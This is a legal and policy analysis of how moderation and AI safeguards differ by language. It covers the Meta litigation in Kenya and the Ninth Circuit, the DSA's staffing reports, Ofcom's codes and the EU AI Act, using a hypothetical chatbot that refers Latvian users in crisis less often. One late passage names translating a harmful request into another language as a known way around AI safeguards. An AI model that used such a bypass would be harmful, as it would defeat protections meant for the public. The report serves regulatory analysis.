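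In May 2026 they asked for a rehearing by eleven judges, as MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reports. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On 1 November, their case was not in the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), which lists the cases the court has agreed to rehear this way. The list doesn't show whether the judges had refused the request or were still considering it.

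On 10 August 2026 a panel of the same court, led by Judge Nguyen (2026), dismissed appeals that Meta had brought before trial in litigation over social media addiction, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court regards Section 230 as a possible defence to liability, not as immunity from being sued. A chatbot vendor that loses a Section 230 argument before a trial judge may therefore have to hand over internal documents, including any tests of its safeguards in other languages, before it can appeal.

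### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. In 2021, when the Ethiopian government was at war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a viral Facebook post accused him of links with the group. Commenters called him a "snake", and some urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

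His son, Abrham Meareg, told Goldberg (*Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*, 2026) that posts had given his father's university department and home address. Abrham says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing (*What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world*, 2026).

On 14 December 2022 he petitioned the High Court of Kenya together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution. Tekle, an Ethiopian who lives in Kenya and has worked for Amnesty International, says he can't safely return home after Facebook posts falsely called him a TPLF agent. The petitioners chose Kenya because a contractor, Sama, moderated posts from Ethiopia and much of the rest of Africa at a centre in Nairobi.

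The plaintiffs want a fund of about $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*, for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook. They also want the court to order Meta to hire more moderators and stop its algorithm from promoting violent posts. Those orders would reduce the safety gap, which damages for one family might not do.

Meta replied that it invests heavily in moderation, employs people with local knowledge and is improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. This doesn't show how well the safeguards worked in 2021. A court would need to know how many reviewers read each language then, how long they took to handle a report, and how many dangerous posts they missed.

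### Why the Kenyan court took the case

Meta asked the High Court to dismiss the petition. It argued that it was a Delaware company with no employees in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that its contractor had stopped moderating in Kenya in March 2023. It also relied on Facebook's terms of service, which require disputes to be brought in the federal court for Northern California or a state court in San Mateo County. The Rohingya suit failed in that federal court. If Meta had succeeded, the Ethiopian claims would probably have faced a Section 230 defense there.

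In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Judge L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya refused Meta's request on 3 April. Kenyan courts reject a claim without a trial only when it is plainly hopeless, and here the parties disagreed about basic facts, including whether Meta had a presence in Kenya. The constitution gives the High Court power to decide whether someone has violated a fundamental right. In Mugambi's view, that power covered anything moderators in Kenya may have done or failed to do, even if the consequences reached other countries.

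Meta had also invoked "constitutional avoidance", the principle that courts shouldn't decide a constitutional question if ordinary law can settle the dispute. It said the dispute was really about a contract. The petitioners answered that they were not complaining about a breach of the terms of service, and that contract law couldn't give them the remedies they wanted. Mugambi held that the principle did not take away the court's jurisdiction.

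The ruling lets the case continue but does not find that Meta did anything wrong. Mugambi certified that the case raised substantial questions of law and referred it to the Chief Justice, who appoints a bench of at least three judges for such cases. Amnesty International, which supports the petitioners and has joined the case as an interested party, reports that Meta then asked for permission to appeal.

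The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, when Meta was to argue against the petitioners' request to add new evidence. No report of the outcome had been found by early December. A ruling on the request would decide whether the judges consider that evidence, not whether Meta is liable.

The Kenyan court's reasoning may not apply easily to a chatbot. Meta needed people to read Amharic posts, and the case was connected with Kenya because they worked there. A chatbot vendor may have no reviewers in the countries where it has users. It could even conclude that hiring local reviewers would make lawsuits against it easier. But a Kenyan harmed by a chatbot in Kenya would have a more obvious connection with the country than Abrham Meareg, whose father died in Ethiopia.

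### The rights in the petition

Unequal treatment of African users is expressly part of the Kenyan case. It appears alongside several other alleged violations of the constitution:

| Article | Right or rule | What the petitioners allege |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Life | Failure to remove incitement led to deaths |
| 27 | Equality | Users in some other countries got better treatment than users in Africa |
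| 28 and 29 | Dignity and freedom from violence | The algorithm recommended hate and incitement to users in Kenya |
| 31 | Privacy | Facebook let people publish others' personal details |
| 33 | Limits on free expression | Meta allowed dangerous posts and benefited from promoting them |
| 46 | Consumer rights | Meta failed to protect users' health and safety |
| 47 | Fair administrative action | Meta left up posts that broke its own rules |

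The Article 46 claim is the kind most familiar to sellers of digital products, since it treats Facebook's users as consumers entitled to a safe service. In the more unusual equality claim, the petitioners say that Meta's preferential treatment of users elsewhere is discrimination by race and by ethnic and social origin. They compare how Meta treats users in different parts of the world, rather than users of different languages.

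The claimants could have alleged discrimination based on language itself. Article 27 of the Kenyan constitution prohibits both the state and private persons from discriminating on that ground. A claimant in Kenya may therefore not need to connect worse protection in Amharic with ethnic origin.

The petitioners still need evidence of the difference in treatment. Meta told the court that the Katiba Institute had not shown any discriminatory moderation affecting people in Kenya. Removal times for similar Amharic and English posts reported in similar circumstances would be much better evidence than the total number of moderators, because a country with fewer posts needs fewer moderators.

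One of the questions Mugambi certified is whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias" between geographical regions. If the bench took "intentional" literally, the petitioners would have to prove much more than a difference in results. Meta could answer that it built one algorithm for everyone and never meant to give Africans a worse service. But Article 27 also covers indirect discrimination, so the bench may not need to find that Meta intended the difference.

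This point would be easier to argue in the running example. If the vendor also offered the hypothetical chatbot in Kenya, a Latvian or Spanish speaker there could base a claim directly on language and cite the lower referral rate. The vendor would then have to justify the difference.

### Linking too few moderators to a death

Meareg Amare's family would have to prove both that Facebook had too few people who could read Amharic and that this shortage caused his death. To prove causation, they would have to show that, with enough reviewers, someone would have recognised the posts as dangerous and removed them in time, and that the killers would then not have attacked him.

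The son's account of his reports matters to the first point because, if he reported the posts before the killing, Facebook didn't have to find them among millions of others. The company's records should show when each report arrived, who or what assessed it, whether that reviewer could read Amharic, and why the post stayed up.

Facebook's failure to remove the posts may turn out to have little to do with language. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect a measure of user engagement. One of its local partners said that staff responded to reports by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". If a fluent Amharic speaker read the posts and left them up under company policy, having twice as many Amharic speakers would not have changed the outcome. Meta might still be liable for the policy, but a safety gap between languages would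 not have caused the death.

The second point depends on what the killers learned from the posts. They followed the professor home from his university, which fits the claim that posts had revealed where he worked, but people in Bahir Dar could have known that without Facebook. Messages on the killers' phones, their testimony, or records of who had viewed and shared the posts could settle this. Removing the original post after thousands of people have seen it also may not remove the danger, because copies may remain.

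Each uncertainty weakens the case. Suppose, using invented figures, that a properly staffed team had an 80% chance of removing the posts in time, and that removal then had a 60% chance of preventing the killing. The chance that proper staffing would have saved him is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, just short of the balance of probabilities, which requires more than 50%. A court that considered the two steps separately could find each more likely than not and reach the opposite result.

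Other people committed the murder, and courts are often reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable. Violence is much easier to foresee from a post that accuses a named man of helping the enemy in a civil war and gives his address than from general abuse of an ethnic group.

Causation would therefore have been even harder for the Rohingya to prove, had an American court reached the question. Persecution in Myanmar began long before Facebook arrived, and soldiers took part in the attacks. Even if better moderation would have reduced the violence, it might be impossible to identify the people it would have saved. If poor moderation had raised the number of attacks from 100 to 130, for example, it would account for 30 of the 130, or 23%. With nothing to distinguish one attack from another, no victim could show that theirs was probably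 among the 30. On these assumptions, the probability for any one victim would exceed 50% only if poor moderation had more than doubled the number of attacks.

The Kenyan court could find that Meta discriminated against African users, and order it to moderate their languages better, without finding that the discrimination caused a particular death. Records of staffing and content removals by language would be central to such an order. European law already requires very large platforms to publish some staffing figures by language.

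### When the chatbot writes the harmful text

Chatbots write their own answers, so the part of Section 230 that protected Meta in the Rohingya case is a poor fit for them. The law covers information "provided by another", and the Ninth Circuit described Facebook as a blank box that other people filled. If a chatbot gives a suicidal user dangerous advice in Latvian, no other user wrote that advice, and under the court's test the company that generated it seems to have contributed materially to it. The Rohingya ruling doesn't decide whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies, because the case was about users' posts.

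Vendors can still argue that the model learned from other people's text and that it answered a user's prompt. The first argument is weak because it would also apply to human writers, who learn from what they read. The second is more plausible when a user asks a chatbot to translate or repeat a passage, or when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word, because someone else then wrote the harmful part.

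A missing referral raises a different difficulty, because the complaint is about something the chatbot failed to say. In the standing example, the vendor could argue that recognising a crisis means monitoring users' messages, and that Section 230 protects it from having to do that. But the user's message hasn't harmed anyone, and the vendor isn't publishing it to others. The user wants a safer response from the vendor's own product. That is closer to an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, than to the Rohingya case. In *Lemmon*, the court allowed a claim that Snapchat's speed filter had encouraged reckless driving, because the alleged harm didn't depend on what other users had posted.

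The more a court treats a chatbot's answers as the vendor's own words, the weaker the vendor's Section 230 defence becomes, but the vendor may then invoke the constitutional protection of free speech. Berzon's reasoning about algorithms carries the same risk for claimants, because she relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court found that platforms make expressive choices when they select and arrange posts.

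Causation is less difficult to prove when a chatbot is blamed for a death, because the harm doesn't depend on someone else reading a post, finding the victim and committing a crime. The vendor may also have the whole conversation, which an expert can repeat in English to compare the responses. A family suing over a Facebook post can't run a similar test, because no one can replay the three weeks before a murder with more moderators. In either case, the family would still have to prove that better protection would have prevented the death.

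The vendor also has less excuse than Facebook for not knowing that its safeguards are weaker in some languages, because it can test a chatbot in every language it advertises before anyone uses it. Facebook's moderators had to deal with unpredictable posts, at a volume no company could read in full.

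## European and British rules on moderating each language

The European Union and Britain both expect large platforms to consider language when they moderate posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to consider language when they assess risks, and the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official language. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, recommends in codes of practice under the Online Safety Act that services consider their users' languages when staffing moderation. Neither law sets a minimum number of moderators for any language.

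### The wording of the Digital Services Act

The strictest part of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. The assessment must cover the service's algorithms and moderation and consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects, including when specific to a Member State", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

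A platform with users in Latvia therefore can't study its moderation in English and assume that the result holds for Latvian. But the sentence only covers what the platform must examine, and doesn't require equal protection in both languages. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and a platform could argue that only a small effort is proportionate for a language with few speakers.

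Article 42 requires very large platforms to report every six months on the staff they assign to moderation for each applicable official language of the member states, including those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. They must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language.

The reporting rule covers only official languages, which leaves out some large groups of users. Many people in Latvia speak Russian, but a platform needn't publish a figure for it because it is not an official language of any EU country. Article 14 of the Act requires the largest services to publish their terms and conditions in the official languages of every member state where they operate. The Act has no equivalent requirement for moderators, and asks services only to report on them.

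### Meta's reviewers by language

INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, has compiled Meta's figures for 2024 and 2025. The same reviewers cover Facebook and Instagram, and many people use both. Adding the two sets of users would count those people twice, so the table compares the number of reviewers with rounded national populations.

| Language | Reviewers | Country | Population (millions) | Reviewers per million people |
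|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | Malta | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Latvian | 4 | Latvia | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Polish | 112 | Poland | 36.5 | 3.1 |
| Estonian | 6 | Estonia | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| German | 470 | Germany and Austria | 92.8 | 5.1 |
| Italian | 427 | Italy | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| Bulgarian | 55 | Bulgaria | 6.4 | 8.6 |

Latvian has 4 reviewers for 1.9 million people, or 2.1 per million, which is about 41% of the German level of 5.1 per million (470 reviewers for 92.8 million people). The size of the language doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Polish has more speakers than Bulgarian but well under its number of reviewers per million. Small teams also can't always keep someone on duty around the clock. Four Latvian reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can cover at most 160 of its 168 hours.

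The ratio is an incomplete measure of moderation in each language. Software may remove a post before any reviewer sees it, and translation lets reviewers judge posts in languages they can't read, although Facebook's Burmese translations in Myanmar show how badly translation can fail. Some reviewers also serve people outside the EU, which helps explain why Meta lists 3,110 reviewers for Spanish.

Moderators who know several languages can be counted under each one. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a standard EU format. Meta counted all its moderators as proficient in English, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 people without assigning them to any language or explaining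 what they did.

User numbers are no more reliable than moderator numbers. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. If a claimant divided the number of moderators by the number of reported users, the result would look precise but be unreliable.

### X and TikTok

An older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* lists 1,275 moderators worldwide. English was the primary language of 1,117 of them, or 88%. Spanish was the primary language of 15, and Italian and Bulgarian of one each. Latvian appears only as a secondary language, for one moderator. X said it had hired according to which languages were most common in the reports its moderators reviewed. That method can perpetuate a gap, because moderators review few reports in a language that none of them can read.

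The number of posts is a better basis than population for comparing moderator numbers across languages, because moderators have to read the posts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* made this comparison with data from 2023 and 2024. Per post, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, the study found that 16 million of X's EU users had no moderator for their national language. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts.

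*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that X's 2023 moderation staff could have reviewed about 1% of hateful posts in Spanish and 25% in German. The exact percentages are uncertain because they assume, among other things, that three people review each post and that each person reviews 100 posts an hour. The difference between the languages is more informative, because the same assumptions apply to both.

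Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had six moderators dedicated to Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok said that it covered at least one official language of every EU member state, which can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators in total in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 two years earlier, according to Social Media Today. That left one moderator for roughly every 50,600 of its 189 million EU users. TikTok made 94.1% of its removals in that period without human review, so the quality of its software in each language now matters more than the number of moderators.

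### Measuring automated moderation

Recall, the share of harmful items that a system catches, is the best measure for identifying a language gap in automated moderation. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 1.00 for the second half of 2025 but a recall of only 0.52. Both figures can be correct because almost all posts are harmless, and leaving them alone counts towards accuracy.

The standing example shows that accuracy figures can hide a large gap between languages. The chatbot's referral rate is its recall, which is 0.95 in English and 0.70 in Spanish and Latvian. Suppose that one message in a thousand comes from a user in crisis and that the chatbot handles all the others correctly. Its accuracy is then 99.995% in English and 99.97% in Latvian. A vendor could truthfully publish those two figures, and readers would hardly notice the gap in recall.

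The Act's requirement to break these measures down by language could therefore be more useful than the staffing figures, but many platforms haven't met it. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so their figures for Latvia combine posts in Latvian, Russian and English. Snapchat explained it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

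*Trading nuance for scale* points out that the Act also doesn't require platforms to report the language of the posts they moderate. Without this information, outsiders can see how many Latvian reviewers a platform has but not how many Latvian posts they removed.

### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission enforces the special duties of very large services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It doesn't appear to have acted against any platform over language coverage. In January 2025, its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, answered a European Parliament question about changes at TikTok. She wrote in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Act has no specific rules on moderation resources, but that very large services should devote enough resources to moderate diligently.

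The Commission has provisionally found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access to public data, and that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions were inadequate, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Neither finding concerns language itself, but better access to data would help researchers measure language gaps.

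If it wanted to bring a language case, the Commission would find a missing breakdown under Article 42 the easiest violation to prove, because it could simply compare the report with the template. To show that four Latvian reviewers are too few, it would need evidence about harmful posts, software and response times.

Users can complain to a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator. BECID's *Digital Services Act Fails to Protect Baltic Users from Harmful Content* describes a test in which the Latvian think tank Providus sent platforms 21 reports of hate speech, disinformation and incitement, and concluded that none led a platform to act. The test didn't include matching reports in English, so it can't show whether language affected the outcome.

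The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) describes a Latvian case in which deepfake videos on Facebook showed well-known Latvian doctors and journalists claiming that vaccines kill. Puriņa, who had a contact at Meta, reported the videos. A month later, Meta replied that it had found no violation. The Latvian coordinator then advised Puriņa to file a formal complaint with evidence.

Article 54 of the Act also lets users seek compensation for loss that a breach has caused. A published risk assessment that left out Latvian could help prove the breach, but the claimant would still have to prove that the breach caused the loss.

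### ChatGPT and the Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer users' questions, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Lawyers had debated whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is. Italian regulators have also disagreed about the legal status of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

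The designation brings ChatGPT under Article 34, so OpenAI will have to consider how its risks differ by language. The staffing rule doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because that paragraph of Article 42 names only platforms. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes the rule as also covering search engines, but adds that the description is not an interpretation of the law. The lack of accuracy figures for each language is a greater loss than the lack of a moderator count, which would reveal little about a chatbot.

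It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that much ChatGPT use involves no web search. A user in crisis is likely to be having an ordinary conversation without web search.

Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function may be one. OpenAI could argue otherwise by pointing to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. The comparison is imperfect because Snapchat's private messages come from other people, whereas ChatGPT writes its answers whether or not it has searched the web. If OpenAI won the argument, the Commission could examine how ChatGPT handles a Latvian-language search about suicide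 but might have no power under Article 34 over a long conversation on the same subject.

The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until early 2028, because the Act allows a year for the first audit and another three months for publication. OpenAI may also remove confidential information from the public version. Before then, vetted researchers can request internal data on systemic risks, and could reasonably ask for data on crisis referrals in each language.

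The vendor in the standing example would have these duties only if it reached 45 million monthly users and the Commission designated it. Its 25-point gap would then belong in the risk assessment, because the gap concerns both language and mental well-being. A smaller vendor with the same gap would have no duty under Article 34 to look for it.

### Ofcom's codes

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* covers services on which people come across material from other users. Under measure ICU C6, large services and those with a risk of several kinds of illegal content should give their moderation enough resources to carry out their own policies and meet their own targets. When deciding how much is enough, they should take into account the language needs of their British users, as identified in their risk assessments.

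This approach is based on the languages users speak, not on which languages are official. A service with many Polish speakers in Britain should consider Polish, although it has no official status there. But the provider may still decide not to hire anyone who speaks it. The measure also depends on the provider's own risk assessment, so a provider that overlooks a language in that assessment has little reason to hire people who speak it.

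Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice* lists performance targets as a separate measure. These targets can hide a gap between languages in the same way. Suppose a service aims to decide 95% of cases correctly. It gets 98% right in English, which makes up 95% of its cases, and 60% right in Polish, which makes up the rest. Its overall score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%, so it meets the target despite getting 40% of Polish cases wrong.

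The codes are not binding, but a provider that follows their recommended measures counts as having met the corresponding duty in the Act. A provider may instead "use other effective measures", according to an Ofcom overview quoted in *Online Safety Act*, a summary of the codes. It must then keep a written record of those measures and how they meet the duty. For example, a platform could replace Polish-speaking moderators with translation software, but it would need to be able to explain how well the software worked if Ofcom asked.

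Ofcom enforces the Act and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act gives users no express right to sue for damages when a platform moderates illegal content badly. The codes' language measure is further limited for chatbots, because a private conversation with a chatbot contains no posts by other users. A chatbot's failure to refer a user to crisis support is also not illegal content, so a platform could follow every moderation measure without correcting that failure.

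### Disclosure or a minimum standard

Disclosure costs companies little. Without it, nobody outside X would know that the company had one moderator for Italian. It also gives regulators and claimants figures that the company can't easily deny. But a platform can comply with a reporting rule by truthfully reporting that it has no moderators for a language, and TikTok cut its staff despite publishing its figures.

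A minimum number of moderators per language would be easy to check, but companies could meet it without much benefit to users. X's single Bulgarian-speaking moderator, for example, would satisfy a minimum of one. A high minimum might lead companies to stop supporting small languages, or to hire moderators when better software would protect users more.

A minimum standard for results suits chatbots better, because vendors can test chatbots in advance. But the rule would have to set a level of protection, not just require equal results across languages. In the running example, a minimum of 90 referrals in 100 for every advertised language would force the vendor to improve its Spanish and Latvian results. If the rule required only equal scores, the vendor could comply by lowering its English score to 70.

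## What the EU AI Act requires for users of different languages

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, doesn't require an AI system to work equally well, or be equally safe, in every language it supports. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, can cover a gap between languages, but mostly by interpretation. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027. Most chatbots aren't high-risk, so the vendor in the standing example would have few duties under the Act that help its Latvian users.

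The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name. A business or public body that uses the system in its work is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

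In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets the new dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
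| Safeguards against sexual images of real people and of children (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring (Articles 9, 10, 13 and 15) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (same articles) | 2 August 2028 |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

High-risk systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that never had to meet the requirements, if its maker first sold it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

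The exemption for older tools could discourage providers from improving them. A provider that retrains an old tool to fix its errors on Latvian job applications might make a "significant" change and bring the whole product under the Act. Leaving the errors in place would keep the product exempt. Nobody has yet decided whether adding or improving a language counts as a significant change.

### A hiring tool that makes more mistakes in Latvian

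Suppose a tool for ranking job applications wrongly rejects 5% of qualified people who apply in English and 15% of those who apply in Latvian (these figures are invented). AI used in employment is on the Annex III list, as the National Law Review notes, so the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Article 9 requires a risk management system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the product against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The article doesn't mention language, but it covers the gap by interpretation, because unfair rejection of Latvian applicants is a foreseeable risk to their right not to suffer discrimination. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but it doesn't have to be the same for everyone.

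The provider's marketing affects how far this duty extends. Article 9 starts from the system's "intended purpose". The definition of that term, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, covers uses described in promotional and sales materials as well as in instructions. A provider that advertises the tool to employers in Riga as able to read Latvian can't later claim that Latvian is outside the tool's intended purpose. If the provider never offered Latvian but could expect employers to use the tool for it, it must still consider the risk as foreseeable misuse.

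Article 10, on data, comes closer to addressing language. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". This list doesn't include the linguistic setting, although Article 34 of the Digital Services Act mentions linguistic aspects. Still, it's hard to see how data without any Latvian applications could suit a tool for Latvian employers. The provider must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 10* summarises these duties in similar terms.

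Representative data may still contain too little Latvian to reveal the gap. If 2% of the tool's users apply in Latvian, a representative test set of 1,000 qualified applicants would include only 20 who do. A tool that wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants who use Latvian would reject three of the 20 on average, but it would have an 18% chance of rejecting one or none, which would look no worse than English. With 200 of these applicants, the chance of a result that looks as good as the English one would be well below one in a thousand. A provider that takes Article 10 seriously therefore needs more Latvian data than the language's share of the market suggests, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

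Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, what known or foreseeable circumstances may reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. If the provider has measured three times as many wrongful rejections in Latvian, use in that language is plainly such a circumstance. But the information goes to the employer, not to the applicants, and the employer may read it and keep using the tool. The disclosure would still make it harder for that employer to argue in a discrimination case that the result was unforeseeable.

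Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life, but the article doesn't mention consistency between languages. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of appropriate accuracy as an open question because the Act covers so many kinds of technology and uses. If a hiring tool has a 5% error rate in English and 15% in another language, its provider could argue that 15% is appropriate as long as a recruiter checks every rejection. An applicant could answer that the English rate is the best evidence of what the tool should achieve. Article 15 sets no threshold, so the technical standards still in preparation may matter more than its wording.

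### Rules about the language of documents

The Act addresses language more directly when it covers documentation. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that instructions should be in a language that the intended deployers easily understand, as determined by the member state concerned (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Latvia could therefore expect a hiring tool's instructions to be in Latvian.

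A provider could meet that expectation with a Latvian manual and still sell a tool that reads Latvian badly. A regulator who checked only the manual's language would miss this problem, and might punish a provider whose tool has an English manual but handles Latvian applications very well.

The manual still matters because Article 13 requires the provider to disclose weak performance there. Another recital, on the Future of Life Institute's website, urges providers to communicate performance figures clearly and without misleading statements. A single accuracy figure for all languages would be a poor way to do that if the provider knew that accuracy was much lower in Latvian. People who use a chatbot for personal purposes don't benefit from these provisions because they aren't deployers.

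### The chatbot in the standing example

The Act regulates the chatbot much less strictly than the hiring tool, even though a missed crisis referral could contribute to a death. Whether a system sold on its own counts as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, and the uses listed in Annex III do not include general conversation or crisis support.

There are three arguments for putting the chatbot in the category, but none is strong. The first is that Annex III includes systems intended to classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, and a classifier that looks for suicidal messages does something similar. However, the vendor intends the classifier to work inside a general chatbot, not in an emergency service.

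The second argument, which relies on the amended definition of a "safety component", fails for an ordinary chatbot. The definition includes a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, and a crisis classifier closely fits this wording. However, a safety component makes a system high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and needs an outside assessment, and an ordinary chatbot isn't such a product.

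The last argument depends on how the vendor markets the chatbot. If the vendor advertised it as a treatment for depression, it could count as a medical device, and possibly as a high-risk AI system from August 2028. A vendor can avoid this by calling the chatbot a general assistant, even if many people use it for emotional support. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

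Article 50 does apply to chatbots, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Its transparency duties apply from August 2026 despite the delays elsewhere, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The vendor must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear, so a notice in English would be hard to defend in a chatbot marketed in Latvian. Translating the notice would not ensure that a suicidal user is told where to find help.

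### Duties for general-purpose models

A chatbot usually runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. The Act has separate rules for companies that develop such models. If the vendor in the standing example licensed its model from another company, those rules would apply mainly to that company.

Article 53 requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The article doesn't specifically require results by language. But a developer that tested refusals only in English arguably has good reason to disclose this, because a company planning a Latvian chatbot can't otherwise judge the model's limits. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

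Article 55 sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The article does not specify which languages the tests must cover.

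The amendments help somewhat when a company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", a phrase that easily covers a known weakness in Latvian. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

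### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply with Articles 53 and 55. It is optional, and developers may comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

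The Safety and Security chapter does not require testing a model in several languages. It requires evaluations in the relevant "modalities", but there the word means text, images, audio and video. The Code is officially available only in English, according to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Some of the chapter's general requirements are hard to meet with English tests alone. Developers must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and check how far anyone has got round their safeguards. Translating a request, such as one for instructions for a biological weapon, is a well-known way round safeguards, so a developer that tests refusals only in English arguably falls short of the state of the art. The chapter also requires tests to reflect how people are likely to use the model, which supports testing in the languages of a product's main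 markets.

These arguments are strongest for the four dangers that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testing for these dangers in Latvian would do more to protect the public from a dangerous user than to help a vulnerable Latvian user who needs a helpline.

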